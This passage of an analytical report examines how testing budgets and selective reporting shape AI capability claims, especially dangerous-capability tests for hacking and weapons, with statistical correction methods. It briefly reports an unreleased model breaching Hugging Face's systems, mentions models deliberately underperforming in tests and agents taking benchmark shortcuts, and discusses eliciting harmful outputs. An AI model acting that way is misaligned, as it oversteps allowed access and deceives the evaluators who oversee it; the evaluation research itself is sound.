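On the easier task, 20 tries give even the weak system a 64% chance of a win, so selective reporting hides the difference between the systems. On the harder task, either system almost always fails on a single try, but 20 tries give the stronger one a real chance of a win. Famous open problems are more like the harder task. A developer that made 20 attempts at one of them and reported both its single win and the number of attempts would give readers better evidence than a developer that tried once.

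## Safety claims: when a developer reports that a model failed

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a protected network. The developer benefits if the model fails, because a success can delay the release or require expensive safeguards. The developer in the opening case kept adding machines because it wanted to win. If the test had been a simulated cyberattack, the same developer could have stopped after the loss on eight machines and announced that its system wasn't dangerous.

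### What a failure rules out

A system that succeeds on 64 machines needs at most 64, while one that fails on eight probably needs more than eight, though it may just have been unlucky. The system that failed might succeed on 16 machines, or no number might be enough.

A reader who takes a failure as proof of inability may therefore underrate the system. This does little harm if the system is a Go program, but underrating a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack could lead a company to release it without safeguards.

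A failure is more reassuring the further the developer went before stopping. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that no amount of hardware would let the system do the harmful task, and a 10% chance for each of the eight levels from 1 to 128 machines. If luck plays no part, failures change the reader's view like this:

| Largest number of machines on which the system failed | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
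|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no amount of hardware would be enough | 22% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

If a system fails a task when run on eight machines, the reader should still think there is a two-in-three chance that it could do the task with more hardware.

A developer's incentives also change in a danger test. Let $H$ be what the developer saves by discovering a dangerous ability before it causes a disaster, and let $L$ be the cost of the safeguards and delays that follow the discovery. If $P(x)$ is the chance that a test with spending $x$ reveals the ability, a purely self-interested developer chooses $x$ to maximise

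$$(H-L)\cdot P(x) - \text{cost}(x).$$

If $L$ is larger than $H$, the best budget is zero, and a developer that must run a test will choose the cheapest one that others accept.

$L$ can be large. In August 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as a result, a significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and the company's monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI published the finding anyway. It had recently seen how large $H$ can be when another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,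 as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

Small budgets also have innocent causes. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public history of its safety policy that some of its early danger tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It also finished one round of tests three days late, which gave staff time to get better performance out of the model. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

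Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer stopped early because of self-interest, a deadline or a lack of money. The reason makes little difference to interpreting the result, because a failure on eight machines is equally weak evidence of failure on 16 in all three cases.

### Rare successes at scale

Luck makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times on a harmful task and it never succeeds. The highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

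$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05,$$

which gives a rate of about 3%. In general, $n$ failures in a row leave open a rate of up to about $3/n$.

If a model's true success rate is 0.1% per attempt, it will fail every attempt in a 100-attempt test with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. But someone who runs it 5,000 times will get at least one success with probability $1-0.999^{5000}$, or more than 99%. A model can therefore look safe in a careful test even though a persistent user would almost certainly get it to succeed.

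To rule out a success rate of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 failures in a row. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid for runs of up to 50 million tokens, that costs about $30,000 per task.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude about cost. A success rate of $3/n$ is still possible after $n$ failures, so the failures show only that a success costs at least about $cn/3$ on average, where $c$ is the cost of a run. This is a third of what the tester spent, so a tester who spends $1,000 on failed runs can't rule out that an attacker would pay an average of $350 per success.

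Published tests for dangerous capabilities sometimes use very few tries. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares testing at eight AI companies, notes flexible token limits in some hacking tests and results from five tries in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model that fails a task five times could still have a success rate of up to 45% on it. Testing many tasks gives a better estimate of the model's average success rate, but the model could still be good at one or two of them.

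Five thousand tries help an attacker only if they can recognise a success and keep trying after failures. An intruder will usually know whether an attack on a live network has worked, but each failed attempt may alert the defenders. If every failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack, a model with a 0.1% success rate gets in before being stopped only about 9% of the time, however large the budget. Checking whether a biological weapon design works takes laboratory work, which may cost far more than the tokens. The number of tries an attacker can make therefore depends on the task as well as the price of inference.

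### What larger budgets revealed in hacking tests

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, provides some of the best evidence that small testing budgets can hide dangerous abilities. Each organisation gave its own private hacking tasks to leading models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agents' history so that the agents could keep working after their memory filled up.

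Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do them.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If each doubling added the same amount, and a safety policy classed a model as dangerous at 20%, this model would cross the threshold at about 14 million tokens. The developer's choice of budget, which most readers would never notice, could therefore determine whether the model was classed as dangerous.

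A clearer case is The Last Ones, a simulated 20-hour attack that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even with enough tokens, models often failed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30%, a tester who gives it three attempts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time.

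The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview. So when a model fails a task, even a later version of the same model may succeed.

Sometimes a token limit is the only reason a model fails. Six of the separate hacking tasks that AISI uses to estimate time horizons would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

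These results don't show that the models could do as much damage outside a test. The two simulated networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. AISI and Irregular also caution that they ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'.

They also tested only hacking, and they cite work by METR suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software tasks. A small budget may be enough for some danger tests, as it was for the medical conversations in HealthBench, but the developer has to show that the score has stopped rising.

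### Which attacker the budget should match

A test can't rule out misuse by actors with a much larger budget than the one tested, whether they are criminal groups or states. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario, and to match how they expect people to use the model. When setting an inference budget for a test, a developer should therefore consider what the relevant attacker could spend as well as what a normal customer would.

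A tester who simply counts failures needs to spend more than the attacker's budget. For three assumed budgets, the table below shows how much a tester would have to spend on a single task, with no successes, to reach each conclusion at 95% confidence.

| Attacker | Assumed budget | To show that a success costs more than this on average | To show that the attacker has less than a 10% chance of success |
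|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | $200 | $600 | $5,700 |
| Criminal group | $50,000 | $150,000 | $1.4 million |
| State | $10 million | $30 million | $280 million |

The tester has to spend about three times the attacker's budget to reach the weaker conclusion and 28 times to reach the stronger one. Testers can afford to test directly against an ordinary user's budget, but testing against a state's budget would cost far too much for even one task, so they have to project from results at smaller budgets.

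AISI's "large" budget looks modest by this standard. At an average of $10 a run, an ordinary user with $200 could pay for 20 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, and a criminal group with $50,000 could pay for 5,000. If a developer tests with a much smaller budget, its results don't cover people who could pay for more with a credit card.

Which attacker to consider also depends on what the model would add. A model that needs $10 million of inference to do a task adds little for a state that already employs experts who can do it, but may add much more for a criminal group that can't recruit them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, while its threshold for new ones concerns a well-resourced team, such as "a program with millions of dollars available"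 and help from recent PhDs.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

A developer can raise the inference compute available to users long after testing a model. In February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models use more compute on each question. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reported scores of 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that o3 had attempted. Google published no safety results with the release, although Google DeepMind had published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an earlier version.

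Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that a company that tests nothing would escape criticism while companies that disclose risks get scrutiny. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google eventually said it didn't think its safety framework required new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would soon share the results.

OpenAI's Noam Brown thought the critics were missing the point. Brown wrote that people could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's by building a scaffold that used even more inference compute. Most companies had designed their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference made much difference. Brown proposed testing models at realistic high spending from the start, for example by measuring what a model could do with $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If companies did that, releasing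 Deep Think probably wouldn't change the risk much, except by giving casual users a good scaffold. In a later talk arguing for score curves, Brown again called for safety frameworks to account for high-compute use.

The upgraded Deep Think ran on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brown was responding to the mistaken belief that it was the existing Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. The new model therefore added more than 38 points, and Deep Think added 7.5. Google had changed the model as well as the spending, so the case for a new assessment was stronger than either side realised.

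Google published a summary of its tests only when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro later that month, so nobody outside the company could have known the result when Deep Think came out. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model did considerably worse on hacking tests with Deep Think than without it once the testers accounted for inference costs. Even at "high levels of inference", Deep Think didn't seem to make the model more capable. This suggests that the mode itself added little hacking risk. But Google doesn't say how many tokens or dollars "high" means, so readers don't know which attackers the result applies to.

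Mowshowitz argues that testing would have been necessary even if Google had changed only the scaffold. If outsiders could already build an equally good one, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a scaffold before releasing it. If they couldn't, the new scaffold gave users new abilities and needed its own tests. Spending $1,000 well on a hard question takes skill, so a product that does it automatically makes the model more useful to an unskilled attacker.

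This is a good argument for a new assessment whenever a product goes beyond what the developer has tested, but not for every new mode. If a developer has shown that a model fails at $1,000 per question with a strong scaffold, the result also covers a later mode that spends $50 with a similar scaffold. Brown's proposal would therefore reduce the number of new assessments but make the first one more expensive.

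### How falling costs age a finding

Even a correct finding goes out of date as inference gets cheaper. Suppose a tester establishes that a harmful task costs $10 million, which puts it beyond most criminal groups. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the average in Epoch AI's data, the same task will cost about $769,000 after one year and

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{13^2} \approx \$59{,}000$$

after two. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year that Epoch AI found for older abilities, it would still cost only about $450,000 after two years.

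A reported failure also becomes less informative over time. If a model fails with a budget of $60 and costs fall 13-fold each year, then two years later an attacker could use the same $60 to buy what originally cost about $10,000, far more than the original test covered.

These projections are based on benchmarks, and the cost of harmful tasks may fall more slowly. Most of the projected fall in cost also comes from newer models, so the original model's running cost falls less. The newer models may have better safeguards, or the company may no longer offer the old one. But if anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards to existing copies.

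Regular testing helps only if it is frequent enough. The EU code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and costs would fall 3.6-fold in that time at Epoch AI's average rate. The code exempts models whose abilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed, so a company might skip an update even though attackers can afford more inference. However, the code separately requires an update if new developments undermine the original tests.

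### What the rules and company policies require

The EU code comes closest to requiring a large inference budget. Companies must use the best available methods to avoid underestimating a model, such as "adapting test-time compute". Their testing teams must have "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs". Companies must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming in tests, a problem that extra compute may not solve.

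None of these passages gives a number of tokens or dollars. That may be sensible, since any fixed number would soon be too low, while a standard without one rises as evaluators adopt larger budgets. But a company can then call a small budget adequate, and outsiders have no figure to hold it to.

The code is more specific about changes after release, and lists an "increase in inference compute" among those that can require a new report. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before offering the change to customers. A product like Deep Think could therefore require new tests before release, but only if the extra compute materially undermines the company's earlier case that the risk was acceptable. The company is the first to judge whether it does. The AI Act itself relies more on training compute. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its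 training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, however much inference users later run.

Anthropic's capability thresholds don't specify an inference budget, but one includes a limit on cost. A model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". A model that could do so only at 20 times the cost wouldn't qualify this way, though it could still meet the threshold by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic commits to publishing its test results in regular Risk Reports, but the required contents don't include how much inference the tests used.

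The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* recognises that a failure doesn't show the limit of a model's ability. It treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. This is the right principle, but a reader also needs to know how far above the bound the true ability might be. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework after the Astra finding. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with laws such as the AI Act, supplements the Preparedness Framework.

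OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows such a policy in practice. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, as highly capable in hacking and in biology and chemistry. It also reports that none reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Larger budgets could overturn the self-improvement finding but would only strengthen the other two.

Google DeepMind uses a "safety buffer", setting an alert threshold below each level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It also tests again when it detects "a significant capability jump". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ran most of its danger tests in Deep Think mode, a sensible choice because users could buy that mode. But if tests use too little inference, the buffer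 may be narrower than it looks. If AISI's illustrative model had a critical level of 30% and an alert threshold of 20%, it would score below both in a test at 2 million tokens but reach the critical level at 50 million.

### Why a danger test shouldn't use an unlimited budget

With enough money, testers could get almost any model to fail a danger test by producing something harmful. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to most possible texts, so a tester with unlimited tries and a perfect verifier would eventually find a dangerous one. Suppose a weak model has a one-in-a-billion chance of success per try and each try costs $10. A success would cost $10 billion on average. If a policy put this model in the same category as one that succeeds for $100, officials could not use the category to decide which of the two to restrict. The policy would also impose safeguards that hinder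 legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks.

Cost is also a barrier to misuse. If a criminal group can hire a human expert for $50,000, it has little reason to spend $10 million on a model that does the same job. Comparing the two prices, as Anthropic does for its researchers, is better than asking whether the model could ever succeed. But the comparison can make a model look safer than it is, because a human expert might refuse the job or report it to the police, and a group might pay much more for a model that does neither.

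AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a finite budget by calculating the average cost per success at different token limits per attempt. When the limit is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. The cost falls as the limit rises, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest average cost is roughly what a well-informed attacker would spend per success.

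This method needs at least a few successes, so it can't set the budget for a task a model has never done. It also assumes the attacker wants the cheapest success, but a group with a deadline may pay more. Still, it answers the objection that there is no sensible place to stop between a few million tokens and infinity.

The argument from cost is strongest for tasks that take millions of dollars of inference. It is a weak defense of a hacking test that stops at 10 million tokens, because an attacker can buy a run of up to 50 million tokens for about $10.

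## How evaluators can correct for chosen spending

An evaluator who doubts a short hacking test can pay for a longer one. Other spending choices are harder to correct for, because the developer holds the logs, the original version of the system and the list of problems it tried. How much an evaluator can correct depends on what the developer shares and on whether anyone planned the test before seeing the results.

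### Repairing a published result

Five repairs are possible after an announcement. They require different information, and each leaves a problem that it can't fix.

| Repair | Information it needs | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the spending as an upper bound | An accurate bill | The gap between the bound and the required spending |
| Add the failed runs and the full list of problems tried | The developer's logs | Attempts missing from the logs |
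| Rerun at half and a tenth of the spending | The original system and money for repeats | An answer that has since leaked into the system's training data or search results |
| Keep trying until the $r$-th success | Repeated tries at the same spending | Differences between this task and others |
| Discount for the number of versions tried | That number and the size of the random error in a score | A winning version that suits the test better than it suits real work |

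Even the simplest correction, treating the spending as a bound, can fail if the reported cost is wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used token logs to recalculate the cost of runs on a public leaderboard of AI agents. The leaderboard listed one 50-task run at $489.29, but their recalculation came to $41.76. The 11.7-fold difference came from cached tokens, which are text that the model has already processed and can reread cheaply.

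Token totals have the same problem. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of agents that build and run circuit simulations, input made up 99% of all tokens over 693 runs, and most of it came from the cache. The hardware had to process only 6% of the total, so an energy estimate based on the total would be about 17 times too high.

The most direct correction is to rerun the system at lower spending, but one rerun at each level isn't enough. In the opening case, an evaluator could run the system ten times on 32 machines and ten times on six, for $1,900. If the system won all ten runs on 32 machines, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that it wins at least 74% of the time at that level. Its success rate on six machines could still be as high as 26% even if it lost all ten runs there.

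An agent that knows it has a tenth of the budget may do better than the first tenth of a long run suggests. METR's warning about scores taken partway through a run applies when an evaluator saves money by using the record of a long run to estimate results at lower budgets. The circuit study gives some idea of the size of the effect. When the agents received a notice of their token budget, the number of runs that hit the limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. Four of the 24 runs without the notice hit the limit with a working simulation already saved, and none of the 16 runs with it did. The energy used per solved task fell by about 40%.

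#### Continuing to the $r$-th success

A developer that stops at its first success and reports $1/N$ will overstate the success rate on average. If it continues to the $r$-th success instead, with $r$ at least 2, there is a simple unbiased estimate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r-1}{N-1}.$$

Inverse sampling means continuing until a set number of tries succeed. The last try is always a success, so its outcome provides no information about the success rate, and the estimate leaves it out of both the successes and the tries. If the target is five successes and the fifth comes on try 41, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%.

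To see why the bias disappears, start with the probability that the $r$-th success comes on try $n$:

$$\binom{n-1}{r-1}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}.$$

Multiplying the binomial coefficient by $(r-1)/(n-1)$ turns it into $\binom{n-2}{r-2}$. The average of the estimate is then

$$p\sum_{n=r}^{\infty}\binom{n-2}{r-2}p^{r-1}(1-p)^{n-r} = p,$$

because the sum adds up the probabilities of every possible time for the $(r-1)$-th success, which total 1. Without the correction, a developer that waits for five successes at a true rate of 10% would report about 12% on average. That is already much better than the 26% from stopping at the first success.

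The estimate is still noisy. When successes are rare, its standard deviation after $r$ successes is roughly $1/\sqrt{r-2}$ of the true rate, so the typical error is about a third with 11 successes and a tenth with 102. If 1% of runs succeed and each run costs $10, getting 11 successes costs about $11,000. A developer that can't afford this can leave out its first success and make a fixed number of new attempts, much as OpenAI did with the Erdős unit-distance problem.

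#### Discounting for many comparisons

An evaluator who knows how many versions there were can subtract the amount that luck is expected to add to the best version's score. When many systems appear on one leaderboard, the evaluator can instead test which differences in score are too large to be luck, with a stricter threshold because there are so many pairs to compare.

Srinivasan and Menzies compared the costs and results of 34 agent runs on 48 software repairs. The top-scoring run cost $170.78, while a run costing $34.16 solved seven fewer tasks (14.6 percentage points), a difference that was not statistically significant. The test uses only the tasks on which two agents had different results. If, for example, the top scorer had solved nine of those and the other agent two, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 6.5% of the time. The 34 runs also form 561 pairs,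 so even if all the agents were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level could produce up to about 28 false positives.

Across seven benchmarks, the researchers listed the runs that no cheaper run had matched and compared each with the next most expensive run on the list. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the extra money bought no improvement that the test could confirm. The agents may still have differed in ability, since many of the benchmarks were too small to detect a moderate difference.

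### Using runs that the budget cut off

A run that reaches its token limit without succeeding is a censored result, but evaluators often drop such runs, which makes a system look too good, or count them as failures, which can make it look too bad.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, so they don't know how long those patients will survive. Their standard method is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of patients still alive at each time. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) gives the formula:

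$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

For AI runs, $t$ is spending, $d_j$ is the number of runs that succeed at spending $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number still going just before spending reaches $t_j$. $\hat{S}(t)$ is the estimated share of runs that need more than $t$ to succeed.

Suppose an evaluator runs the same task five times, with a budget of $20 for each of the first two runs and $60 for each of the other three. Three runs succeed, at costs of $10, $30 and $50, and the other two run out of budget.

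| Spending | Runs still going | What happens | Estimated share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 | One succeeds | 80% |
| $20 | 4 | The budget cuts one off | 80% |
| $30 | 3 | One succeeds | 53% |
| $50 | 2 | One succeeds | 27% |
| $60 | 1 | The budget cuts one off | 27% |

The evaluator counts the run that ended at $20 among those still going at $10, then removes it from the calculation without counting it as a success or a failure. This gives an estimated 73% chance of success within $60. Dropping the two unfinished runs would give 100%, and counting them as failures would give 60%.

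The curve can also be used to correct the estimated cost per success. The three successful runs cost $30 on average, but this figure is too low. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a run that stops at success or at $60 costs about $39 on average. Dividing by the 73% chance of success gives about $54 per success. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only five runs, and the curve can't show what would happen beyond $60.

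The method assumes that the cut-off does not depend on how the run was going. That holds in the example because the evaluator set the budgets beforehand. Suppose instead that every run could have used $60, but the evaluator stopped one at $20 because the agent was repeating itself without making progress. If that run would never have succeeded, the right estimate is 60%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 73% is too high.

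Agents that give up cause the same problem. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a second language model ended a run when it found three or more consecutive answers with the same meaning. Among runs without feedback, this rule ended all those on HealthBench, 94% on FrontierMath and 66% on TerminalBench. Most of the unsuccessful runs therefore ended because the model had stopped producing new answers, and an evaluator who treated them as cut off by the budget would overestimate the benefit of more tokens.

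These figures also change the interpretation of the flat curve on HealthBench. The limit was 10 million tokens, but no run without feedback reached it. The experiment shows that this scaffold couldn't use a larger budget, but it is weaker evidence of what a model could do if it kept working.

To compare models, an evaluator can estimate a hazard, which is the chance that a run ends at the next step given that it has lasted this long. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses both a Kaplan–Meier curve and a hazard model for agents that could take up to 20 steps. The event it times is an agent's decision to end the episode by making a claim, but the same model would work for successes:

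$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{X}_i^T\boldsymbol{\beta}.$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the hazard for agent $i$ at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ lets the hazard vary between steps, and $\mathbf{X}_i$ records the model and the test conditions. An unfinished run contributes data from every step it completed. If the hazard falls towards zero, longer runs are no longer worth paying for.

#### How AISI estimates time horizons

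AISI has to handle cut-off runs when it estimates time horizons for hacking. It describes its method as a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". This appears to mean that a run counts as a success at a given budget only if it succeeded within that many tokens. AISI then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, which in its usual form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log h)}},$$

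where $h$ is the time a human expert needs for the task. The 80% horizon is the value of $h$ at which the curve passes through 80%. The penalty discourages extreme values of $a$ and $b$, which would otherwise be a problem when a model solves nearly every task.

This method measures success within a stated budget, and repeating it at several budgets shows how much the budget matters. Unlike a Kaplan–Meier curve, it doesn't try to estimate what a cut-off run might have done later. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the estimated horizon of the leading models doubles every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller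 one.

Accounting for the budget better can't make up for a shortage of hard tasks. When AISI described its test suite, the longest task took a human expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon for the best models seems longer than any task in it. AISI measures its uncertainty by recalculating the horizons on 1,000 random resamples of tasks and runs, and the upper limits are very high for models that solve almost every task.

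Leaving out the hardest problems can distort a trend in the other direction. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens models need for mathematical programming puzzles with the time taken by the fastest human solvers. For GPT-5.4, tokens rise with human time to the power 0.64, which suggests that the model handles harder puzzles better than people do. But the fit includes only puzzles the model solved at least half the time, which, as the paper notes, effectively ignores those that were too hard. Those puzzles would probably have needed the most tokens, so the true curve may be steeper.

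### Planning the spending in advance

An evaluator can avoid many of these corrections by planning the test. The evaluator chooses a series of increasing budgets, such as $10, $100 and $1,000 per run, decides how many runs to do at each budget and when to stop testing, and commits to publishing the results for every budget.

If each rung has the same number of runs and costs a tenth as much as the one above, all the lower rungs together add about 11% to the cost of the top one. If each rung costs half as much as the one above, as in the opening case, they add almost 100%.

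Results at every reasoning effort can show that the highest one was unnecessary. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast world events, reports results for GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning efforts. Accuracy was much higher at "high" than at the lower settings, but "xhigh" brought no further improvement. A reader who saw only the "xhigh" score might have thought that the model needed the extra reasoning to reach it.

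Evaluators need to compare models at the same budget, and preferably at several budgets. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave 15 agents up to an hour for each task in a set from scientific software. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. These data come from one-hour runs, so the agents might have ranked differently if they had known they had only ten minutes.

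Agents with the same time limit can also spend different amounts. On average, Astra took 9.4 minutes and cost $3.56 per task, while Fable took 16.8 minutes and cost $7.90. Astra's final score on the study's leaderboard was 63.1%, and Fable's was 67.1%. A reader told only that both agents had an hour wouldn't know that Fable cost about twice as much.

Choosing the budget in advance also reduces the number of runs needed. Evaluators who draw a whole curve and then pick the most attractive point need a margin of error that holds for every point at once. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers this takes for a method that generates up to 64 answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a standard design needs 192,000 answers, or 3,000 sets of 64, to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points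 at all 64 budgets with 95% confidence. For a single budget chosen beforehand, about 1,000 sets would be enough.

Much of the larger cost is avoidable, because the standard design treats the questions as a random sample. At a budget of 64 answers, about three-quarters of the variation arises because some questions are harder than others. An evaluator who asks every question equally often doesn't need to average out that variation, provided the claim is only about those 100 questions.

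Evaluators can also test agents on tasks held back from developers. *AI Agents That Matter* warns that without such tasks, agents can take shortcuts that work only on the benchmark, even if nobody intended this. The paper argues that the held-back tasks should match the claim being tested. An agent for one website needs new tasks on that site, whereas an agent that supposedly works on any website needs tasks on sites it hasn't seen. Newly written tasks also solve part of the problem of hidden attempts, since a developer can't have practised privately on a task that didn't exist.

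A written stopping rule can set a required level of precision instead of a fixed number of runs, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends. For example, evaluators could continue until a 95% interval for the success rate is no more than 20 points wide, which takes a little over 90 tries if the system succeeds half the time. A developer following this rule can't stop just because the results look good. The method assumes that the test items come from a well-defined population and that the model behaves consistently throughout. It can fail if someone chooses the next item in response to earlier results or if the model changes during the test.

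#### E-values

Evaluators sometimes can't know in advance when testing will stop, because money may run out or a release date may change. E-values let them check the results as often as they like and stop at any time while keeping the chance of a false finding within a chosen limit.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor shouldn't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence against it.

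Suppose a sceptic thinks a system solves at most half of a certain kind of puzzle. A bettor starts with $1 and bets everything on each puzzle at these terms: a success multiplies the money by 1.6, and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. If the system solves exactly half, the average multiplier is

$$0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1,$$

so the bettor breaks even on average. If the system solves fewer, the bettor loses on average.

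After the nine successes and three failures from the earlier example, the bettor has

$$1.6^9 \times 0.4^3 \approx \$4.40.$$

Four more successes would raise this to $28.82. If the system had solved the first seven puzzles, the bettor would already have had $26.84.

Ville's inequality says how impressive such winnings are. In the form given by *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), if $E_t$ is the bettor's money after $t$ puzzles and the sceptic's hypothesis $H_0$ is true, then

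$$P_{H_0}\left(\sup_t E_t \ge c\right) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Suppose each bettor stops playing on reaching $20. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so the bettors' average money can't rise above $1. If more than 5% of them reached $20, they alone would bring the average above $1.

So an evaluator can check after every puzzle, then stop and reject the sceptic's claim as soon as the bettor reaches $20. If the claim is true, the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%. An ordinary 5% test doesn't guarantee that limit if the evaluator can stop after any puzzle.

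Letting the bettor choose when to stop means the test needs stronger evidence. Five successes in a row would be significant at the 5% level in a test planned for five puzzles, but the bettor needs seven. The terms of this bet suit a system that solves 80% of the puzzles, for which reaching $20 takes 16 to 18 puzzles on average. If the true rate is 60%, the bettor's money tends to shrink even though the sceptic is wrong. A poor choice of bet makes the test less likely to find a real difference, but it doesn't cause extra false findings.

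*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to audits in which the tester chooses where to look next based on what has already gone wrong. Ordinary significance tests lose their guarantees in such audits because they require a sampling plan. E-values are therefore useful for danger tests, where a good tester follows up on anything suspicious.

E-values don't protect readers from a developer who hides failed games. If a developer tries 20 useless versions, gives each a separate bettor and announces only a winner, the chance of a false finding can be as high as 64%. Readers who know the number of versions can easily correct for this by averaging the bettors' money, because the average is also a fair game. With 27 versions, the bettors together need $540, an average of $20 each, and one very successful bettor can supply all of it.

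### Projecting from cheap runs to expensive ones

All of these methods concern spending that someone has tried. An evaluator with $10,000 who wants to know what an attacker could do with $10 million has to project, but can check how well projections have worked on a smaller scale.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues wanted to predict whether any of many thousands of queries would get a model to produce harmful instructions. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer to that query. A tester who counts only successes learns little from 1,000 refusals, because two refused queries may have chances of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and the most dangerous queries account for most of the risk.

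Their method looks at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. Each probability $p$ is first converted into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

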